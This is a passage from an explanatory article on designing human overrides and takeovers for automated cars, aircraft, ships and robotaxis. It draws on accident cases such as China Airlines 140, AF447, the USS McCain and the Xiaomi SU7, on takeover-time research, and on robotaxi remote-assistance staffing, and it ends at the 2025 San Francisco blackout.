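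A newer crash suggests that accelerator presses are even harder to interpret. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) describes a Tesla Model 3 that left a residential street and killed Martha Avila inside her house. A Tesla vice president said that the driver had overridden the automation by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car was going 73 mph. The police and the US road-safety regulator are investigating. A full press seems to be the clearest command to accelerate, but a panicking driver can also make one by mistaking the accelerator for the brake, so a higher threshold would not separate the two cases.

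### China Airlines flight 140

On flight 140, a pilot's push reached the controls, but the autopilot worked against it through a different part of the tail. The Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994 with the first officer flying by hand. According to the official Japanese report, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), he accidentally activated the go-around lever, which is used to abandon a landing. This increased the thrust and switched the flight guidance to a climb.

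The first officer pushed the control column forward to return to the approach path. The crew then engaged the autopilot, which was still in go-around mode and so commanded a climb. *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, explains that the autopilot drove the horizontal stabiliser towards its nose-up limit to compensate for the push.

In this mode, pushing on the column did not disconnect the autopilot. The column moved only the elevators, while the autopilot moved the stabiliser against them, and for a while the two roughly cancelled each other out. The aircraft kept descending, so the push seemed to be working, but the longer the pilot pushed, the further out of trim the aircraft became.

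When the crew did disconnect the autopilot, the stabiliser stayed where it was. The aircraft slowed, and its automatic stall protection applied full thrust. The engines hang below the wings, so the extra thrust pushed the nose up further. The captain took over, could not get the nose down and tried to go around. The aircraft pitched up to more than 50 degrees, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

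The investigators criticised the design of the flight control computers as well as the crew's errors and poor training, according to FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya airport*. Airbus had already recommended a software change that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode if a pilot pushed or pulled with about 15 kg of force (roughly 150 N), but China Airlines had not yet installed it. Regulators made the change mandatory after the crash.

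An autopilot can have good reason to ignore a push on the column during an automatic landing, because a pilot who leaned on it by accident could otherwise disconnect the autopilot a few metres above the runway. But the autopilot should not also trim against the push. If the software had frozen the stabiliser whenever the pilot opposed the autopilot, or sounded a warning, the crew would have faced a much smaller imbalance when they took over. As on the 737 MAX, the elevator that the pilots moved by instinct had less power than the stabiliser that the automation was moving.

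### USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain lost track of which console controlled the steering as the ship was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the busy Singapore Strait, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019).

At 5:19 a.m., the captain noticed that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the engines at the same time. According to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the captain ordered the helmsman to keep the steering and a second sailor at the next console, the lee helm, to take the throttles. While making the change on touchscreens, the sailors accidentally transferred steering to the lee helm too. They also unlinked the throttles for the two propeller shafts, so that a command to one no longer moved the other.

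The helmsman had been holding one to four degrees of right rudder against the current. The transfer returned the rudder to the centre, and the ship began to turn left. The helmsman's commands now had no effect, so he reported that he had lost steering. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller at first, which turned the ship further left. Sailors in the emergency steering compartment at the stern then took control and briefly applied more left rudder. The ship crossed into the tanker's path, and the collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

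Nothing had broken, and the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* states that steering was available throughout. The crew had been running the system in a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against accidental transfers. Professional Mariner quotes the investigators' description of this as a "unilateral transfer", meaning that one station could take the steering without confirmation from the other. This is useful if the first console has frozen and cannot confirm the transfer, but it is a problem if nobody notices that the steering has moved.

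The NTSB concluded that the touchscreen design had made the crew's errors more likely, and also criticised their training. In 2019, the Navy decided to put physical throttles and a traditional helm back on its destroyers. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reports that sailors surveyed after the accident had overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. A preference is weaker evidence than a trial comparing the two designs, but this one has a plausible basis, since a sailor can tell at a glance, or by touch, whether two levers side by side are at the same setting. The levers alone do not show which console is in command, and a physical throttle that sends its signal through software is no more hard-wired than a touchscreen.

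### HMNZS Manawanui

The New Zealand survey ship HMNZS Manawanui sank after a similar misunderstanding, this time about an autopilot. On 5 October 2024, it was heading north towards a reef off Samoa at 6 knots. According to *Final sinking report finds additional causes* (2025), in the Australian shipping publication DCN, it was about half a nautical mile from the reef when the crew tried to turn to starboard and the ship did not respond.

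The crew of HMNZS Manawanui were using the controls for the azimuth thrusters, propellers that swivel to steer the ship, but these controls could not change the ship's course while the autopilot was engaged (Schuler, 2025, *Loss of New Zealand Navy Ship Linked to Training Deficiencies, Autopilot Confusion*). According to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), the crew did not realise the autopilot was on and concluded that the thruster controls had failed.

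At 6 knots, the ship would have taken about five minutes to reach the reef, but it accelerated. DCN's *Human error caused Manawanui loss* reports that the ship first hit the reef at about 18:17, at more than 10 knots, and travelled another 635 metres before getting stuck. Somebody disengaged the autopilot at 18:27, and full control of the propulsion returned. All 75 people on board survived, but the ship sank the next day.

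The official finding was human error, and the standard procedure for a thruster failure included checking whether the autopilot was on. But the crew's mistaken belief that the thrusters had failed fitted everything they could feel, because an unresponsive control feels the same whether it has failed or the autopilot has priority. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) found twelve further contributing factors, so a better control would not have solved everything.

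One possible remedy is to let a large movement of the thruster levers disengage the autopilot. The threshold would have to be fairly high so that a sailor who bumped a lever during a survey didn't take the ship off its line. A less risky alternative is an alarm that sounds whenever somebody moves a lever that has no effect because the autopilot is on. A false alarm would do little harm because it wouldn't change the ship's course, and such an alarm would have alerted the Manawanui's crew to the problem.

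### Sharing one control

Haptic shared control avoids the moment of transfer altogether. The person and the machine both push on the same wheel or stick, and each can sense the other's force. The control moves according to the sum of the two. In a simple version for a car, the machine applies a torque proportional to the gap between the wheel's actual angle and the angle it prefers:

*machine torque* = *K* × (*preferred angle* − *actual angle*)

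The stiffness *K* sets how strongly the wheel resists a driver who steers away from the machine's target angle. If *K* is 0.1 N·m per degree, holding the wheel 20 degrees from the target takes 2 N·m, or about 11 N at the rim. If *K* is 0.5, it takes 10 N·m, or 53 N, which is hard work. Designers can also cap the torque so that any driver can overpower the machine when it is badly wrong.

A slight disagreement between the driver and the automation produces only a slight force on the steering wheel, so the driver has no override threshold to discover. The driver can yield to the force, overpower it or steer somewhere in between. The force also lets the driver feel which way the automation is steering, since a tug to the left means it is steering left.

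In *Sharing Control With Haptics*, Mulder, Abbink and Boer (2012) tested this with 42 people of varying age and driving experience in a fixed-base simulator. Participants drove through curves by hand and with shared control, and the researchers also ran the automation without a driver at three haptic settings. Compared with driving by hand, shared control reduced the largest sideways error by 11%. Drivers also reversed steering direction 16% less often, so they got a better result with less effort. The automation alone reduced the largest error by 35%.

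So the driver's involvement reduced accuracy somewhat, at least while the automation worked well. The case for shared control is that a driver who is already holding the wheel will notice and correct the automation's bad decisions sooner than one who is only watching. That is plausible, but the improvement in ordinary curves doesn't show it. A driver might also learn to follow the wheel's tugs even when they are wrong.

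Shared control requires a person to have their hands on the control, so it suits a supervising driver much better than a fallback user watching a film. The force they feel must also reflect what the machine is doing. The first officer of flight 140 could feel that the column was heavy, but he could not tell from this that the autopilot was moving the stabiliser.

### Choosing between hard-wired and intuitive

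An intuitive override is better when the person has very little time or no training, but it relies on working software to read it, so a hard-wired override is better when that software may be at fault. Many functions need both an instinctive movement that stops the fault temporarily and a separate, hard-wired switch that keeps it stopped. The movement should leave the system in a state where the switch is safe to use. The cut-out on the 737 MAX did not guarantee this.

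More serious consequences of accidental use justify a higher threshold or a better guard, as long as the operator can still use the override in the time available. The times in the table are rough guides.

| Fault | Time available | User | Cost of accidental use | Suitable design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car picks a bad speed or gap, with its software working | 1–2 seconds | Ordinary driver | Low | Intuitive: pedals and wheel with light thresholds |
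| Car's steering motor pulls the wrong way | Under 2 seconds | Ordinary driver | Moderate | Combined: a capped motor torque that the driver can overpower, and a separate circuit that cuts the motor |
| Shuttle's computer freezes at walking pace | A few seconds | Passenger or attendant | Low | Hard-wired: a large stop button |
| Aircraft trim runs away | Several seconds | Trained crew | High | Combined: opposing the trim on the column interrupts it, and a guarded switch keeps it off |
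| Drone heads out of its permitted area | Several seconds | Trained operator | Very high | Hard-wired: a guarded termination switch with its own radio link |
| Ship does not answer the helm in a narrow channel | A minute or two | Trained crew | High | Combined: a physical helm with a clear "in command" light, and independent steering at the rudder |

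## Giving the human enough time to take over

A steering wheel that responds to the lightest pull doesn't help a driver who is still watching a film. People have to go through several steps before they can use the controls sensibly, and most of those steps produce no wheel or pedal input.

### The steps of a takeover

| Step | What the car can detect | How it can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice the alert | Perhaps a glance at the display | The driver is asleep, or mistakes the sound for a phone |
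| Look at the road | Eyes and head turned forward | A quick look misses the car alongside |
| Understand | Almost nothing | The driver sees roadworks but not that the lane is closed |
| Decide | Nothing | The driver freezes, or swerves when braking would be safer |
| Act | Steering force and pedal movement | Too much steering, too little braking |
| Regain stable control | A steady path and speed | The car weaves or skids |

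The steps overlap, and an alert driver can complete them in a few seconds. Drivers often put their hands on the wheel long before they understand the situation, so hands on the wheel don't prove that a driver is ready, as the Key Largo crash showed.

Researchers disagree about when a takeover ends. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and identifies two common definitions. Under the first, the takeover ends at the first physical sign, such as a hand on the wheel or a button press. Under the second, it ends at the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. Liang and colleagues prefer the second definition, partly because the time people take to get into position hardly varies between situations, which suggests that getting into position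 is mostly reflex.

A driver who makes a deliberate but bad input, such as wrenching the wheel after one second, has a short takeover time but may run off the road two seconds later. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* therefore adds a stabilisation time, which lasts until the car's sideways acceleration and rate of turn are back within their normal range.

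The speed and quality of a takeover also seem to depend on different things. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reports a simulator experiment in which drivers who were more aware of their surroundings responded faster, especially with reflexive movements. Spare mental capacity mattered more for how well they then drove.

### What the experiments measured

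Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-urgent takeovers in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*. Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports that 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h) and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Those with another task took longer, and their times varied more. The slowest driver had no reason to hurry and might have taken over faster in an emergency, but the 25.7 seconds shows how long a driver can take to respond to a non-urgent request.

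*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Liang and colleagues report that the mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. People took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a phone or tablet, and when they had already taken over earlier in the same experiment. They also responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual alert. Age had no consistent effect.

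Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that the 2.72-second average comes from an analysis of study means, so some individuals may have been much slower, and that it measures how quickly drivers took over, not how well. They add that the drivers who crash are the outliers. If one driver in 100 needs more than ten seconds, and 100,000 cars each issue one handover request a day, 1,000 requests a day will take more than ten seconds. Designers who plan around a typical reaction time, as Boeing did with its four-second assumption for the 737 MAX, don't allow for slower drivers or pilots.

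Drivers also tend to take over more slowly when they have more warning. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Shahini and colleagues (2023) in which the mean takeover time rose from 2.05 seconds with a five-second warning to 2.60 seconds with a ten-second one. Other experiments found little or no rise. The studies in the review recommended warnings of 5 to 15 seconds. On average, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds and had about six seconds left, so most of a good warning period is for what the driver does after the first input. If the request comes much earlier, drivers may treat it as a false alarm and ignore it.

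Newer experiments vary the warning and the driver's condition, and they differ in what they count as taking over:

| Study | Set-up | How the driver takes over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time budget study, 2025 | 37 people, warnings of 4, 8 and 12 seconds with a countdown | Presses a button on the wheel |
| Attention study, 2025 | People who may be reading, 8-second limit | Presses a pedal or button, or turns the wheel |
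| Sleep study, 2025 | People resting at 45 degrees, 30-second alert | Resumes driving after the seat has raised them |
| Early control study, 2026 | 41 people aged 20 to 35 | Researchers record the first seconds of manual driving |

These are, in order, *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), *Highly automated driving* (2025), *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025) and *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026). The times from such experiments can't be compared directly, because pressing a button after three seconds is a very different result from having the car steady after three seconds.

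Simulator studies probably overstate how ready people would be to take over on the road. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants went through nine takeovers at 100 km/h, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. A real fallback user might go weeks without a takeover request. The 41 people in the early control study had a mean age of 23. These designs work well for comparing warnings, but less well for establishing how long a tired 60-year-old needs to take over.

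Data from real cars have not yet settled how much time drivers need to take over. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis by Favarò and colleagues (2019) of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with mean takeover times of 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Those drivers were probably professional testers who were already watching the road. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examines takeovers in everyday driving and notes that earlier reviews found people respond to a takeover much as they respond to an emergency when driving themselves.

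### How far ahead the car has to know

If a car holds its speed *v* during a warning of *t* seconds and then brakes at a rate *a*, it needs this much road:

*distance* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

The table uses a ten-second warning and braking at 4 m/s², which are also the figures in UN Regulation 157.

| Speed | Travelled during the warning | Needed to stop | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | About 200 m |
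| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | About 375 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | About 525 m |

At 130 km/h, a car covers more than two-thirds of its total stopping distance while waiting for the driver to take over. Braking twice as hard would shorten the total by only about 80 metres.

Few sensors can reliably identify a stationary object half a kilometre away. An industry insider quoted in KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* said a common camera-based method works up to about 100 metres on a motorway and becomes less reliable beyond 60. A car with a detection range of 100 metres would have to travel at about 32 km/h or less to give the full ten-second warning and still stop in time.

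A long warning works for limits known in advance, such as the end of an approved motorway, roadworks marked on an up-to-date map or a forecast of heavy rain. If the car first detects an obstacle with its own sensors, it has to start braking by itself. Stopping from 130 km/h requires a sensor range of at least 163 metres when braking at 4 m/s², or about 82 metres at 8 m/s², plus the short distance travelled while the car processes the sensor data.

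Some faults give no useful warning. A tyre can burst, a load can fall off a lorry, or a steering motor can fail in a bend. The worst case is an obstacle that the sensors miss, because then no alert comes. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real cars in situations where their automatic steering reached its limits. The takeover request came only about half a second before the cars left their lanes. The fastest mean takeover time of any study in Zhang's analysis was longer, at 0.69 seconds.

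### Supervising and looking away

A half-second warning would be indefensible in a level 3 car, whose fallback user may be watching a film, but it is consistent with the design of a level 2 car, where alerts only supplement the driver's own supervision. That driver should already have seen and understood the situation, and perhaps decided what to do, before any alert sounds.

A level 2 driver who has stopped paying attention needs as long to recover as a level 3 user but is not promised a warning. The better the system drives on ordinary days, the easier it is for the driver to stop paying attention. Carmakers therefore have to hold the driver's attention at level 2, while at level 3 they have to make sure that the user is awake and then give that person enough time to take over.

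### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui, China, with its level 2 navigation system steering and controlling the speed. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead and diverted traffic to the opposite carriageway. The car hit a concrete barrier and caught fire, killing all three people inside.

Fortune (2025) reports that the system had been on for less than 20 minutes and had already warned the driver about not holding the wheel. Carscoops gives the times that Xiaomi published from the car's log:

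| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle and begins to brake |
| 1 second later | The driver takes over, turns the wheel 22 degrees left and presses the brake to 31% |
| 2 seconds later | The driver turns slightly right and presses the brake to 38% |
| Soon afterwards | The car hits the barrier at about 97 km/h |

The log does not show exactly when the impact happened. Global Times' *Xiaomi releases statement on reportedly fatal accident involving SU7 EV* (2025) puts it two to four seconds after the warning. At the average of the two speeds, the car would have covered about 59 metres in two seconds or 118 metres in four. Stopping from 116 km/h takes about 65 metres at 8 m/s². Even instant full braking would not have stopped the car in time with two seconds' warning, but with four seconds, a driver who reacted within one second and then braked hard would have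 needed about 97 metres and could have stopped.

This driver did well by the usual measure, taking one second, much less than the average in the experiments. But KrASIA notes that hard braking typically means pressing the pedal to at least 60%, and an engineer it interviewed called such a sharp turn at that speed extremely dangerous. The driver completed the "act" step without enough time to do it well, and perhaps without understanding what was ahead.

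The car had no other safeguard. According to TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025), its automatic emergency braking did not respond to barriers, guardrails or traffic cones, partly to avoid false alarms. The car also had no lidar, which might have detected the barrier sooner.

In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 cars for a software update. *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks* (Wu, 2025) reports that China's market regulator found defects in how the system recognised, warned of and handled certain extreme situations. The finding supports the view that the driver was not the only weak point, but the detailed timeline still comes from the manufacturer. Accident reports in China are usually not public, according to *Locked doors trapped driver in fatal 2025 Xiaomi Corp crash* (Hindustan Times), which covers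 a later crash.

National Business Daily (2026) reports that guidance from China's Supreme People's Court lets injured people claim from both the driver and the manufacturer when a defect and a driver's mistake together cause the harm.

### Air France flight 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 took the controls as soon as the autopilot disconnected, and had minutes rather than seconds to respond. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, with two co-pilots in the cockpit while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the autopilot disconnected, the flight control computers also switched from normal to alternate law, which has no automatic stall protection.

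The table follows the final report (2012) of BEA, the French air accident investigation agency. It counts from the moment the autopilot disconnected.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 s | The co-pilot in the right seat says "I have the controls" and raises the nose |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot notices that the speed readings are lost |
| 31 s | The left speed display becomes correct again |
| 46 s | The stall warning begins to sound continuously; the flying pilot adds full thrust and keeps pulling |
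| About 1 min 37 s | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 min 23 s | The recording ends |

The aircraft could still fly, and its engines worked normally throughout. The procedure for losing airspeed readings was to hold a suitable pitch and thrust, and small, gentle inputs might have been enough for the first few seconds. Instead, the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

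The crew noticed the alert and acted on it, but never understood their situation. The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. BEA thinks the flying pilot may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast. The guidance bars on his display, which crews were supposed to switch off under the procedure, reappeared with a cue to raise the nose. He may also have shared a common belief that this type of aircraft could not stall, which was true only under normal law.

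The stall warning then became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings, and the warning stopped although the stall was at its deepest. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

The automation handed over an aircraft that was harder to fly than usual, at night and in turbulence, and at the same moment withdrew a protection the pilots were used to. More time would not have helped much without better information, because each second of pulling back on the stick made recovery harder.

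A Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter in May 2026 and fined each €225,000, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted both in 2023. AP's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict* reports that both companies said they would appeal.

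### Watching the driver

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes can check the "look" step, which a sensor in the steering wheel cannot. At level 2, it can trigger a warning when the driver looks away for too long. At level 3, it can detect that the user has fallen asleep, so that the system can request a takeover earlier or stop the car.

Most of the evidence on drivers' gaze is about predicting slow responses, and predicting one does not by itself prevent a crash. Liang and colleagues call gaze a strong predictor of a delayed response, but they are inconsistent about how well established the measure is. In their text they describe visual attention as consistently validated and ready for use, while in their summary table they rate it as "emerging" and note that poor light or an obstructed view can interfere with the camera. A camera also cannot detect whether drivers understand the situation,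 since they can look straight at a closed lane while thinking about something else.

### Staging the alert

Evidence that alerts should include sound or vibration is stronger, because Zhang and colleagues found across many experiments that such alerts lead to faster takeovers. The gain is modest, though. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues (2019), which Liang and colleagues include, people watching a video took over in an average of 2.42 seconds after a visual alert and 1.95 seconds after one that combined light, sound and vibration. A car at 130 km/h travels about 17 metres in the time saved.

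A staged warning starts gently and becomes more insistent. In the sleep study, the seat first raised the driver, a voice announced that the automation would end in 30 seconds, and a tone sounded every five seconds before becoming continuous. This gives a drowsy driver time to understand what is happening, but it requires that the car can identify the point where automation must end at least 30 seconds ahead.

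A more ambitious idea is to fit the warning to the driver. Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long the driver will need and adding a buffer. A driver expected to need four seconds in heavy traffic might get twelve seconds of warning, and one already watching an empty road might get seven. *When Context Dominates* (2026) cites work in which alerts that adapted to the driver's mental state improved takeovers. The weak point is the prediction. Errors matter most for unusually slow drivers, whom the system is least likely to have learned about, so a generous minimum warning time would still be necessary.

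### Keeping control during the handover

The car can also make the takeover easier by continuing to drive until the person is ready. If it slows at 1 m/s² during a ten-second warning at 130 km/h, it covers 311 metres instead of 361 and then needs only 85 metres to stop. The total distance falls from about 525 metres to about 396. The driver also takes over at 94 km/h, when a clumsy turn of the wheel does less harm. Slowing down increases the risk that someone runs into the back of the car, so the system has to monitor the traffic behind.

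*Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* describes a system that compares the time left before the hazard with the predicted time for the whole takeover, including stabilisation. If the takeover will probably take longer than the time left, the system strengthens the warning and immediately starts braking or holding the lane. For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s with 130 usable metres left has 4.3 seconds, so the system would act if the driver would probably need six.

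The case for continued control by the system rests more on physics than on trials, but the physics is hard to dispute. Designers still have to decide when the system should give up control. The driver's first touch of the controls is a poor signal, because in the SU7 case the driver had control only one second after the warning. The system could keep braking for an obstacle until the driver clearly brakes harder or steers around it. But it would have to yield to a determined driver, because it might have detected an obstacle that isn't there.

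### Practice

According to the BEA, the co-pilots of flight 447 had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in recovering from a stall there. People often cite the accident as proof that pilots lose skills, but these pilots may never have had the relevant ones. Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves operators out of practice is still plausible. The flying pilot had logged 368 hours but only 16 landings in the previous six months, which suggests that long-haul pilots spend little of their time handling the aircraft.

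BEA recommended regular exercises in manual flying, including stalls at high altitude, and AP reports that the crash changed pilot training. Such training has to include surprise, because a crew that expects a stall can rehearse the recovery perfectly and still fail to recognise a real one.

Ordinary drivers get no simulator training. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers take over faster if they have already done so once in the same experiment, so a few rehearsals on a quiet road would probably help a new owner. But the effect was measured within a single session, so it is weak evidence that practice would still help a driver eight months later.

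## Intervening when nobody on board can drive

Practice at taking over does not help a robotaxi passenger who is a young child or asleep. Someone may still have to intervene, usually a remote operator or a person who has just walked up to the car. The table lists who might intervene and suggests limits for each. The limits matter because a thief could also use a control intended for firefighters.

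| Person | Should be able to | Should not be able to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passenger | Ask the car to pull over, talk to a human, open the door once the car has stopped | Steer, or restart a car that stopped because of a fault |
| Remote assistant | Answer the car's questions, suggest a route, order a stop | Send the car into something that its sensors detect |
| Remote driver | Slowly steer and brake a car that cannot move by itself | Drive faster than the delay in the video allows |
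| Police officer or firefighter | Immobilise the car, move it or have it moved, close an area to the fleet | Send commands without proving who they are |
| Recovery crew | Switch off the automated driving, release the brakes, tow the car | Put the car back into service without a check |

### What a passenger can do

*Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California DMV's rules for test vehicles, defines a passenger as an occupant with no role in operating the vehicle. A passenger may summon the car and enter a destination, but does not monitor or drive it. A passenger's stop button is best treated as a request. The car should acknowledge it at once, so that the passenger doesn't try the door, and then stop somewhere safe before unlocking.

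On a motorway, a car told to pull over could take several minutes to reach a safe place to stop. This is acceptable for a passenger who feels sick but not for one who smells smoke. A second button that stops the car in its lane would let the passenger get out sooner, but a child could press it at 100 km/h. One compromise is to connect the passenger to a remote assistant, who under the California rules must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its current path. This depends on a network connection and a quick answer, so a guarded emergency button that works without a network may still be worth having. Stopping can also be the wrong response, for example when people outside are threatening the passenger and the car needs to drive away.

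In a filing to California's public utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) says it tells passengers in a stuck robotaxi to stay seated with their belts on, but lets them use their own judgement about leaving. Support staff contact passengers when the software detects an interrupted trip, and passengers can also call through the screen or the app. Staying inside is sensible beside fast traffic, but passengers need to get out of a burning car, so the doors also need a mechanical release that works without power.

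### Advising a car and driving it

Remote assistance means helping a car without driving it. Under the California rules, a remote assistant can give the car information, advice or a new goal, or tell it to fall back to a minimal risk condition. A remote driver does some of the driving in real time. If a delivery lorry is blocking a lane, an assistant might check the camera images and confirm that it is parked. The car then plans its own way around the lorry and still brakes for a cyclist. A remote driver would steer the car around the lorry and would have to notice the cyclist on a screen.

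The California rules are also stricter for remote drivers than for remote assistants. A remote assistant needs training and a valid driving licence. A remote driver also needs a state permit, three years with a valid licence, a nearly clean driving record and no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same requirements to commercial services.

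At low speed, the two roles are harder to separate. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, some of Waymo's US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph (3 km/h), but had done so only in training. Tesla's remote staff can take control and drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

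That document reports on an inquiry that Markey, a US senator, opened in February 2026 with letters to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Markey's office regards the figure as evidence of how autonomous the cars are, but it is ambiguous, because a car that requests help too often may be safer than one that proceeds when uncertain. Without the figure, though, nobody outside the companies can work out whether they have enough remote staff.

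The companies also told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The senator's office cites an NTSB investigation that casts doubt on this, in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. A car can reject advice to drive through a pedestrian it has detected, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer when it has requested help because its software could not resolve the situation.

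About half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines and hold local driving licences, which Senator Markey's office considers inadequate for advising cars on American roads. California's rules require a valid licence but do not specify which country must issue it. Markey's office does not know whether the assistant involved in the school bus error had a US licence, so it is unclear whether having one would have prevented the error.

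Remote assistance also begins only if something triggers it. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its staff do not passively monitor cars to identify when they should intervene. This saves a great deal of labour, but a car that assesses its situation incorrectly, as the Cruise robotaxi did, may never send a request for help.

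### Delay and bandwidth

A remote driver sees the road as it was a moment ago, and the car receives each command a moment after the driver gives it. The table combines both delays, using figures the companies gave Markey's office. Where a company gave only one figure, the table assumes the same delay in each direction.

| Connection | Total delay | Distance at 16 km/h | Distance at 50 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
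| Waymo, US staff | 0.30 s | 1.3 m | 4.2 m |
| Motional | 0.38 s | 1.7 m | 5.3 m |
| Nuro | 0.40 s | 1.8 m | 5.6 m |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 0.50 s | 2.2 m | 6.9 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 1.00 s | 4.4 m | 13.9 m |

The driver's reaction time adds to the delay. If the driver takes one second to react, a car at 50 km/h travels another 14 metres before it begins to brake. Nearly all the companies said that their staff do not drive the cars, so for them these distances are hypothetical. Tesla, whose staff can drive the cars, gave no delay figures.

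Markey's office cites a 2019 study suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance. An extra fifth of a second hardly matters for a stationary car waiting for an answer, but the answer may be dangerously out of date when it arrives. A gap that was clear in the video may now contain a pedestrian, so the car has to check again before it moves.

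Remote driving also needs more bandwidth (the amount of data a connection can carry each second) than remote assistance, which can often rely on still pictures or a short clip. Suppose a remote driver needs live video from four cameras at 4 megabits per second each. One car then sends 16 megabits per second, and 20 stranded cars near the same mobile phone mast send 320, which may be more than the mast can receive. Reducing the picture quality saves data but makes the driver more likely to miss a cable on the road or a hand signal.

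Several companies told Markey's office that if their cars cannot reach remote staff in time, they aim for a minimal risk condition on their own, typically by pulling over. California requires companies to have a backup communications network and to describe what the car will do if the link fails or deteriorates.

### How a queue builds up

Even with a good connection, a car has to wait if nobody is free to answer. Suppose 100 cars request help at once, ten people are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds. The first ten cars get answers after 30 seconds, the next ten after a minute and the last ten after five minutes. The table compares three ways to shorten the queue.

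| Change | Last car answered after |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5 minutes |
| Twice as many staff | 2.5 minutes |
| 15 seconds per request | 2.5 minutes |
| Only one car in five needs to ask | 1 minute |

A sustained surge is worse because the backlog keeps growing. If ten people can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive every minute for an hour, 300 cars will be waiting by the end, and the newest will wait 15 minutes. If requests then fall to 15 a minute, clearing the backlog will take another hour. In real traffic, the waiting cars also block other cars, which may then ask for help themselves.

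Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. If each car asked for help once an hour and each request took 30 seconds, the staff would receive 50 requests a minute and could answer 140. That margin is comfortable as long as the cars run into trouble independently, but a power cut is a common-cause failure that affects them all at once.

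### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and that they worked during smaller outages.

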